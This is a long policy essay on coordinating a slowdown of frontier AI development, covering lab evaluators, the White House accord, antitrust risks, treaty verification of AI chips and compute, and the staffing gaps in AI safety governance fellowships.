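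Evaluators make cheating easier to detect. In the invented example of companies A and B, a penalty of 40 and a 50% chance of detection meant that A should pause only if it was at least 92% sure that B would too. If evaluators raised the chance of detection to 90%, the expected penalty would rise from 20 to 36 and the threshold would fall to about 72%. But someone has to impose the penalty, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said what it would lose if an evaluator caught it breaking a promise.

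A rival also has to trust the evaluator. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. David Sacks answered that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", as quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* traces the connection through METR's funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but Open Philanthropy has helped fund it. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The same article claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture has a large contract to protect, though no such family connection.

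None of this shows that METR would hide a violation, and its report on the Hugging Face attack was critical. But OpenAI or Meta might reasonably refuse to rely on an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen. A professional contract drafter would ask who appoints, pays and can dismiss the evaluators, and whether they may tell a rival company what they find. A common solution in commercial disputes is to let both sides pick from an agreed list and pay into a shared fund.

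According to Amodei's post in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The delay was the most concrete slowdown to follow from the essay, but a rival could hardly confirm it, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin. A promise not to start before a given date, or not to use more than a given amount of computing power, would be easier to check.

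Amodei's November essay was mainly about legislation. Two of its five principles deal directly with speed. One limits how far AI systems may improve themselves without people, and the other is a general rule on pacing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei calls the five principles a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to assume careful engineering can make the risk acceptable, since otherwise Anthropic could not justify competing for the lead.

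### The White House accord and Jay Clayton

Donald Trump at first rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 19 September, Trump said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Ten days later, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

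The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company could follow all of these rules for supervising itself and still develop models as fast as before, which probably explains why Zuckerberg could sign the accord two weeks after declining to endorse Amodei's plan. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor may only review records afterward, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch a training run as it happens.

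On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton had spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The commission oversees the audits of listed companies, so he knows how boards and auditors respond to embarrassing results. This background suits the accord well but is less useful for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train. For that, he would need technical staff like those at the UK AI Security Institute.

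A former regulator could also mediate between the companies, as Amodei asked the government to do. But a mediator from the White House cannot make a deal legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because only Congress could grant it.

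### When an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without hearing any justification, normally including agreements to limit output. A court could treat an agreement between AI companies to delay better models as a limit on output.

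Felstead compares four designs for a coordinated pause, which the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each design, an evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities, and if a model fails, several developers should stop work on similar models.

| Design | Why the other companies stop | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
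| Contract between companies | They have promised each other to stop | High, because a court may condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to stop when told | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation orders them to | None |

Embedding evaluators in labs is, by itself, compatible with the voluntary design. If METR worked inside several labs and a failure at one obliged the others to stop, METR would become a shared auditor. Felstead's most troubling point is that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the companies made an agreement.

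Companies may not be able to defend an agreement on the pace of development against an antitrust claim by citing safety. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic risks to outsiders. A company's lawyer would still have to warn that a case could take years and that damages could be three times the plaintiff's loss.

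Other lawyers are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output in the long run. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, says the law does not prohibit companies from legitimately working together on safety and security, so they need no exemption (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Kanter was speaking of safety work in general, and he probably did not mean an agreement on release dates.

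Wording can affect how a court classifies an agreement. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, told Clubic that the labs had limited their options by talking about slowing down, and that they could have presented joint safety procedures with later releases as a side effect. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. Under the second arrangement, however, the companies promise each other very little about pace.

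Companies can run into antitrust trouble even over safety procedures if they agree to do no more than the minimum. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the US antitrust division, sees a similar danger if AI companies jointly decide not to adopt a safety measure.

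Companies have had little official guidance on what they may agree with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the Trump administration opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. The statement would cover the Frontier Model Forum's work, but not agreements on release dates. A company can also ask the department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

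The September lawsuit shows that public statements can be enough to prompt a case, even though three executives endorsing a rival's essay may not amount to the agreement that the plaintiffs have to prove. Axios reported that Altman had said in July that the industry might have to pace development, so his lawyers can argue that he reached this view independently. According to Huamani, he also said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. By early October, however, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

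### The former officials whom the companies have hired

The companies do have people with experience of government and negotiation. These are some of their best-known appointments.

| Person | Earlier post | Work for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the US National Security Agency | OpenAI board member, on its safety and security committee |
| Chris Lehane | Aide in the Clinton White House and campaign strategist | Head of global affairs at OpenAI |
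| Sasha Baker | Senior Pentagon policy official | National security policy at OpenAI |
| George Osborne | British chancellor of the exchequer | OpenAI's partnerships with national governments |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council official | National security policy at Anthropic |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft on economic and geopolitical trends |
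| Roy Blunt and Jon Tester | US senators, one from each party | Anthropic's advisory council on national security |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House | Anthropic board member |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser to Trump | President of Meta, working on investment and partnerships |

Most of this work is winning government customers, influencing laws, and finding money and sites for data centres. Osborne, for instance, joined OpenAI to persuade governments to build AI infrastructure with it. The companies did not announce any of these people as negotiators with rival labs, but some would be well suited to that job. Chhabra led the American team at the 2024 talks with China, and Sunak brought China and the leading labs to Bletchley.

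A former official who works for one of the companies may still struggle as a mediator, since the other side will assume he represents his employer. The companies would do better to have such people negotiate for them and find a mediator whom none of them pays. Former diplomats may also be inclined to start with a private conversation, which would be dangerous if the subject is when two competitors will release their products.

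### Could a few executives settle the matter themselves?

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of agreeing to pause AI development. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) observes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and asks what exactly prevents them from agreeing to pause. She suggests that if the four decided on it together, they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to verify the pause. They would also need China's leader to agree, and she asks whether he is really beyond reason or incentives. The executives are rich, powerful and skilled, and Hassabis was a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy, but she doubts that they are trying very hard.

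Grace published this in April, and events in September partly tested it. The other three executives publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared, so agreement in principle was as easy as she had suggested. But over the next eleven weeks, the visible results were the evaluators, an unenforceable accord and Anthropic's six-week delay. Grace could reasonably reply that a day of social media posts was not the best the executives could do.

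Old quarrels are one obstacle to agreement. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI safely, but they later fell out and Musk sued. A commenter on *An easy coordination problem*, a copy of Grace's post on the forum GreaterWrong, remarked that Musk had already made a deal with Altman once. A mediator could help by carrying proposals between people who do not trust each other.

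Investors are another obstacle. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to their companies among the legal risks of pacing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but its shareholders can still sell their shares. Amodei tries to address this problem by promising a coordinated slowdown that would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

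A company that trails Anthropic may dislike that promise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead, so a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit it best. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is sincere but doesn't think company heads should set the pace. A fair bargain might let weaker companies catch up a little or share in the leader's revenue. The four would have to negotiate such terms, which are the kind antitrust lawyers would fear most.

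Grace's list also leaves out Zuckerberg. According to Townhall, Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and the company made over $60 billion in profit last year. Meta could therefore afford to continue while others paused, and it might take the lead if the pause lasted more than four months. The four would need either Meta's agreement or a law that binds the company.

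The executives have little to offer China, because only the American government can relax the export controls on chips. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an understanding with China. Romero reports that after Amodei's September essay, the Global Times accused him of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Xi Jinping would probably take a call from the four executives, but he would want to know Trump's position.

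Antitrust law is the biggest gap in Grace's argument. A private meeting at which four competitors agree to stop developing products is close to a textbook violation, and the Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes. But the law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition, and the plaintiffs in the September case do not object to such lobbying. The four executives could therefore agree on the text of a bill, sign it jointly and use their considerable influence to get Congress to pass it. A law would also bind Meta. The executives would need legislative drafters and people who can estimate how members of Congress will vote.

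## Proposed treaties on advanced AI and the staff they would need

A law passed by Congress couldn't bind a developer in Beijing, so several research groups have drafted international agreements to restrain advanced AI and worked out how each country could check on the others. These plans indicate what staff a treaty would need, because nearly every clause includes a task that someone would have to do.

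*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys possible ways to check compliance. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, presents a six-layer verification scheme based on 18 expert interviews and earlier research. MIRI's *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later want to.

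"AI 2040: Plan A", published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree by 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement, *AI 2040*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers" but want to avoid the risks that come with the growth.

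### A cap on training compute

Barnett's central rule caps *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train one model. People could keep using existing models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier developers cannot do without computing hardware, and that hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

The cap in the treaty would soon be out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The estimates Barnett cites put the reduction at between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips and three months today. At the slower rate, about 41 chips (10,000 ÷ 3⁵) could train it in the same time after five years. At the faster rate, three chips would be enough after two years. The cap would have to fall at the same rate to keep preventing developers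 from training that model.

Barnett's regime therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. Monitors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is feasible as long as only a few people can advance the frontier. The interviewers would have to know machine learning well enough to notice what a researcher leaves out. Most people with that knowledge can earn far more developing new methods than monitoring other researchers.

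Safety researchers would also be needed to judge whether the cap serves its purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a limit without showing that the resulting model is safe. The AI safety community does train such researchers.

### Finding the chips

Governments have to declare where their chips are before anyone can enforce a cap. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Timed signals between future chips and servers around the world could verify where the chips are, though a spy who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

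In Plan A, the two governments trace chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may visit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario. In a world with 10 million AI chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, and Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with such a small share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group acknowledges in AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a later post on further research, that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

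Many people already have most of the skills for this step. Customs investigators and forensic accountants trace goods through shell companies, and intelligence analysts look for hidden sites. Barnett points out that governments may not want to reveal chips in military data centres, so persuading their own defence ministries to declare them may be the harder task.

### Monitoring what the chips do

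Baker and colleagues split the checking into two parts. Inspectors confirm that a country used its declared computing power as it claimed, and that it is not using any undeclared computing power in known or hidden data centres. Six largely independent layers of checks could contribute to both parts. The methods and weaknesses in this table come from their paper, while the staff are inferred from the tasks.

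| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of what they ran | A rival may not trust the manufacturer | Chip designers, cryptographers |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Network and hardware engineers |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use to estimate total computing | Analysts probably need separate, trusted computers | Electrical engineers, machine learning specialists |
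| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Conspirators may be few and loyal | Lawyers, investigators |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Technical interviewers, interpreters |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries cannot easily check it | Intelligence officers, analysts |

The sensor layer depends on *compute accounting*, which is like auditing a company's books. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and auditors can confirm 6.9 million by re-running samples of the declared work. If a banned training run takes 2 million chip-hours, the unexplained 300,000 are too few to hide one. But seven such data centres would together have 2.1 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough, so someone has to add up the gaps across a country and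 from month to month.

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the technical layers aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. They were more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Oxford researchers made deliberately pessimistic assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and still concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

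Engineers will probably be harder to find than money. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The engineers would have to protect a device against a government that owns the building and employs everyone in it. People with this experience mostly work for chip companies, defence contractors and intelligence agencies. Kokotajlo wants companies to set up whole divisions for the work.

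### What an AI inspectorate could copy

The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has roughly 300 inspectors for about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Member governments pay about €150 million a year for this work through the regular budget. Recruits usually have a degree in science or engineering and several years of experience in the field. A course of about three months teaches them to audit records, measure nuclear material, apply seals and notice anything that doesn't fit a country's declaration, and includes practice at a working plant.

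An AI agency could copy much of this course. It could recruit data-centre technicians for the simpler work, since many of them could learn to count chips and check seals. Far fewer people can tell a disguised training run from ordinary use. The agency would also need inspectors of several nationalities, because countries can reject individual IAEA inspectors and would surely want the same right over AI inspectors.

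Even well-trained inspectors can miss what a government does not declare. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting. The IAEA then sought wider access and began training inspectors to look for signs of undeclared work.

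The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under their 1987 missile treaty. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Uppsala University (2026). The Pentagon created an agency for this work in January 1988, and inspections began that July. The agency could start quickly because the armed forces already employed missile specialists and Russian linguists. Its first director, Roland Lajoie, was an army officer who spoke Russian and had served in Moscow.

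An American inspectorate for AI would need Chinese speakers who know data centres. Many engineers at American technology companies speak Chinese, but those with family in China may struggle to get a security clearance. So far, these engineers get little training in inspection. Uppsala University brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students for two days in April 2026 to work with treaty data. Similar events could introduce engineers to the field, but the engineers would still need practice at real sites.

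### Protecting secrets during inspections

Companies and armies keep some of their most valuable secrets in the data centres that foreign inspectors would visit. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty online to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the commentary in the treaty's *Article VII*, inspectors would get only the information they need, and would not see military secrets or users' data. The article makes a new international agency responsible for developing better monitoring technology and leaves the details of governments' support to an annex.

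Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem when they visit private factories. Their treaty lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during some inspections. This wouldn't work for AI inspectors, who would come to examine the computers. Instead, a device that both countries have vetted could analyse the data inside the building and report only whether the work matches the declaration. Building the device would require cryptographers, and agreeing on what it may report would require negotiators who understand what each side fears losing.

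The same devices could help a government spy on its own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that Plan A's optical taps would make it technically trivial for officials to read almost anything people ask an AI. Plan A includes a promise that some consumer services will not store users' questions, but a government could drop that promise and keep the rest of the plan. In the comments, a member of the scenario's team replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private use. A privacy lawyer would want the treaty to guarantee that larger share and set a penalty for violations.

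### Judging a suspected breach

A sensor might show that a data centre is using more power than its declared work can explain. The cause could be a faulty meter, new cooling equipment or a secret training run. Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as with the small earthquakes of 1958.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could avoid some of these disputes by making refusal to cooperate with inspectors a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what was inside the building. Lawyers would then have to define how long a host may delay a visit before the delay counts as a refusal.

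IAEA inspectors report what they find, and a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Referral wouldn't work against the United States or China, because each has a veto on the Council. An AI treaty between them would need its own way to settle disputes, and they would have to agree on it before either had a stake in a particular case.

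Plan A leaves most of this to national leaders. In its 2031 episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. The GreaterWrong critique calls this only half a deal. Each country could destroy the other's computing capacity but would lose its own, and they would have no set procedure for resolving a dispute before it reached that point. The warning of an AI emergency might also be a disagreement among experts, which is less clear than a missile launch detected by radar.

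The scenario's team replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, thought even this loose arrangement was better than the present situation, and would welcome an improved design. That is reasonable for a first draft, but Beijing and Washington would want to see the procedure before they signed. Trade lawyers know how to write one, with consultations first, then a panel ruling, then limited retaliation. They also know how such systems fail. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

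Governments already employ sanctions officials and military planners who could respond to a treaty violation. The proposals are more explicit about extreme measures than about the smaller penalties that would come first. Barnett accepts that military force might be necessary in extreme cases and expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would use it. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* notes that gathering chips in declared sites would make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating the treaty. A threat to bomb a data centre over a late report is hard to believe, so someone would also have to negotiate penalties for small breaches.

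### What the proposals assume about politics

Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume committed support from key decision-makers. The Plan A scenario assumes that American leaders make only good choices, while other countries pursue their interests as usual. According to Carnegie Endowment researchers, the real talks in Geneva in 2024 began less smoothly because the two sides had expected different conversations.

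After publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project wrote, "We're much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI." It asked people who understand the politics to study how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal, and whether an easier version could keep many of the benefits. A reader commenting on the announcement doubted that politicians would even connect AI with China. The same reader pointed out that the scenario leaves out the possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies, which could be a popular election promise. An experienced political operator might have raised that omission before publication.

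Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy requires. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox give a 5 to 20% chance to Plan A or something like it. A recommendation can be worth making at those odds, but they suggest that the political work deserves as much attention as the hardware.

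The same is true after the agreement is signed. Friedman also cites the paper's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and halving that would reduce the ten-year figure to about 28%. The people who run the institution, calm disputes and explain the deal to each new government could bring the risk down.

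Kokotajlo expects the agreement to need a great deal of diplomacy. He compares it to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, and imagines hundreds of officials on each side calling each other constantly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) provides for such staff by giving a central AI project a geopolitics division, which would prepare for diplomatic crises such as the theft of a model or a threat of military action.

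### Domestic rules first?

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers depend largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. Scher and Thiergart also accept that a treaty may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead. The first hires would then be people who can get a law through Congress and run a regulator. Private evaluators, like those Anthropic has let in, could start work before any law passed.

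The case for starting with domestic rules is weaker if China is close behind. The GreaterWrong critique puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether it will grow or shrink. A lead that short would leave little time to start on verification if domestic rules proved insufficient.

Barnett argues for early preparation because governments would struggle to undo some developments later. He classes a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. A president who changes his mind can send negotiators to Beijing within weeks, but he cannot complete two years of hardware development in that time or recover smuggled chips. He also could not prove to China that an American company had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because the files of today's largest open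 models take up only about a terabyte.

Scher and Thiergart note that many of their mechanisms for verifying a treaty would also work for domestic regulation. An American regulator could keep a register of chips and place resident inspectors in data centres, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The government would then learn how companies try to evade the checks, and it would have trained staff if it later signed a treaty.

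Domestic regulation would give these inspectors no practice in negotiating with Beijing or deciding what a Chinese inspector may see. Barnett recommends starting talks early too, for instance by exchanging the locations of major data centres, and warns that a war would make diplomatic channels extremely hard to rebuild. Negotiators may need a longer head start than verification hardware. The more hopeful estimates for the hardware are one to two years, while a diplomat can easily spend a decade learning Chinese, working in Beijing and becoming senior enough for officials there to take her calls.

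## Research fellowships and the people the AI safety community trains

The AI safety community trains far more researchers than negotiators, administrators or political operators. Most newcomers enter through a fellowship, a temporary programme in which they work on a project under a mentor, often for about three months. Research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and governance fellowships probably a few hundred. The imbalance goes back to how the community first understood the danger from AI.

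### Why recruitment began with researchers

People who worried about advanced AI in the 2000s and 2010s mostly asked how to design a system that would do what its makers intended, so they recruited mathematicians and computer scientists. Few studied how to slow AI development, and many dismissed the idea.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accused the community of being less ambitious about slowing AI down than about building safe AI. For about fifteen years, people around her had been willing to attempt a superhuman AI of perfect goodness. When that proved hard, they still wouldn't consider trying to stop others from building dangerous AI, because it would mean coordinating many people. Grace thought the first guess about whether slowing down would work should be "probably", though she didn't claim to know, and that the idea deserved serious thought before anyone rejected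 it.

Grace had collected many reasons for rejecting a slowdown in AI development. A slowdown might mainly hold back careful American developers and let reckless ones elsewhere win. Campaigning for it would offend researchers at AI companies, whose friendship helped safety work. Convincing AI professors of the risk seemed practically impossible, and convincing the public even harder. Grace also suspected less respectable motives, such as discomfort with obstructing someone else's project. She thought the phrase "slow down AI" made people imagine sabotage or terrorism, when it could equally mean lobbying companies to agree on when to pause.

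Some of these objections are now weaker. So many employees of AI companies signed the pacing letter in 2026 that fear of offending them no longer seems a good reason to keep quiet. The worry about losing a race to other countries is still serious, and Trump and Amodei both want the US to keep its lead.

Grace pointed out that people have restrained valuable technologies before. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on their own experiments and then agreed on research guidelines. Countries barely pursue human cloning, though not because of a treaty. These cases show that coordination can come from professional norms or stigma as well as from treaties. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because AI companies can expect far more revenue than anyone expected from human cloning.

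Her essay also lists ways to slow AI: organising researchers who think their own work is dangerous, negotiating with funders and chip makers, getting labs to agree on precautions in advance, and changing how journals publish risky results. The employees' letter of July 2026 was close to the first. Most of this work suits organisers, negotiators and lobbyists better than it suits people who study neural networks.

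Grace warned that she had seen only her own part of a large community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) gives a somewhat wider view, based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were asked, among other things, what big mistakes the community had made. Many were researchers, including the head of a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models.

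Three of the 17 interviewees said that the community had underestimated its chances of winning public support and getting policy passed. Most people in AI safety had long considered policy a "dead end", according to a passage that readers discuss under *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*. One interviewee blamed a mistrust of governments among rationalists and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems. The question was open-ended, so the other 14 may have agreed without thinking to mention it.

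One of those readers defends the early technical focus, arguing that the first rationalists had so little political aptitude that they would probably have failed at policy and might have done harm. As an example of harm, the reader cites a conference the community held in Puerto Rico and connects it with the founding of OpenAI. The reader thinks the right time to start on policy was when politically minded people began to join. This is a fair warning against sending researchers to do politics badly. But politically minded people had little reason to join a group that thought politics was hopeless, and the community could have looked for them earlier.

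### What the fellowships produce

In late April 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed published work on hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. The first two rows of this table follow Zurek's estimates for graduates. The last row is a rough count by people who run such programmes.

| Kind of work | Fellowship programmes | Fellows expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
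| Research | More than 20 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Governance and policy | 15 to 20 | Several hundred, at a guess |
| Operations, community-building and other non-research work | About 7 | About 300 |

Some programmes take both technical and policy fellows, so the rows may overlap and the figures don't add up to a total for the field.

The fellowships are good at producing researchers. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. It says it has supported more than 630 participants, and that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. Zurek doubts that most other fellowships do better, and thinks that short or remote ones may do worse. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, calls the community remarkably successful at recruiting, and wants to copy its methods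 for other problems that advanced AI may cause.

Governance fellowships prepare people for several different jobs. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists programmes including Horizon and TechCongress, which place people in Washington; Talos, which prepares them for European policy work; and the GovAI Fellowship, which trains researchers. It also lists Tarbell, for journalism, and Frame, for communications. None of these mainly trains negotiators or diplomats.

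The fellowships produce a few hundred governance graduates a year, which is a lot for such a small field. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 500 people worked at roughly 45 non-technical AI safety organisations. If that is about right, the fellowships could replace much of this workforce every year. The organisations are unlikely to be short of young people who want to work on AI policy, unless most of the graduates go elsewhere.

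Less is known about the careers people had before they joined. Zurek found no reliable estimate for 2026 of how many people work full-time in AI safety, whether in research or other roles. She believes that many leaders of AI safety non-profits are or were researchers, but she has no statistics on this. None of the UK AI Security Institute's three directors came from the AI safety community, but governments have their own supply of administrators, while a non-profit in Berkeley has to recruit them.

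### What governance employers ask for

For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke (2023) talked to a small number of people hiring at research groups, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could develop policy, which meant judging whether a policy would do any good and then saying which office should use which legal power to carry it out, and what could go wrong. Few people could do both. Some governance teams at AI companies also wanted staff who could build consensus inside the company, the kind of work that decides whether a board will honour its chief executive's promise.

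Clarke also reported that junior researchers knew too little about how governments make decisions and about relevant law, including competition law. They could spend too much effort learning who was doing what in AI governance, which is useful but easy to pick up. A reader who had judged a contest for AI policy proposals added that entrants tended to overlook whether the organisations that would have to comply could understand a new rule or prove they were following it.

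These interviews are more than three years old and came before most of the agreements and laws that governance staff work on today. At the end of 2025, MATS did a newer round with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Those who spoke about governance said the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They also lacked a sense of political timing and of how to build relationships across party lines, which people learn mainly by working in government.

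MATS suggests placing fellows in congressional offices, government agencies or bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, where several parties with different interests have to agree. This seems to prepare fellows for coordination better than writing a policy paper alone. At the Forum, for instance, a fellow would see which subjects a company's lawyers won't let its engineers discuss. But MATS's interviews were mostly about technical work, and the governance findings come from a smaller part of the sample.

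Zurek drew on five posts to list the skills that governance jobs may require:

- understanding of political institutions and how they work in practice
- social skills, including cooperation with people who disagree
- clear writing and explanation for non-experts
- strategic judgement, including political timing and a willingness to accept partial wins
- a combination of technical and policy knowledge
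- deep knowledge of one subject, such as AI chips or China's AI industry
- careful reasoning about evidence
- the ability to carry out plans under pressure

Someone with all of these skills would be a good adviser to a negotiator. The items on partial wins and disagreement come close to bargaining, but the list omits estimating the least that another party will accept, drafting text that two governments can read the same way, and carrying offers between rivals who distrust each other. This is possibly because few AI safety organisations have needed to staff a negotiation. Employers tend to ask for skills they already use, so hiring surveys are a poor guide to jobs that don't exist yet.

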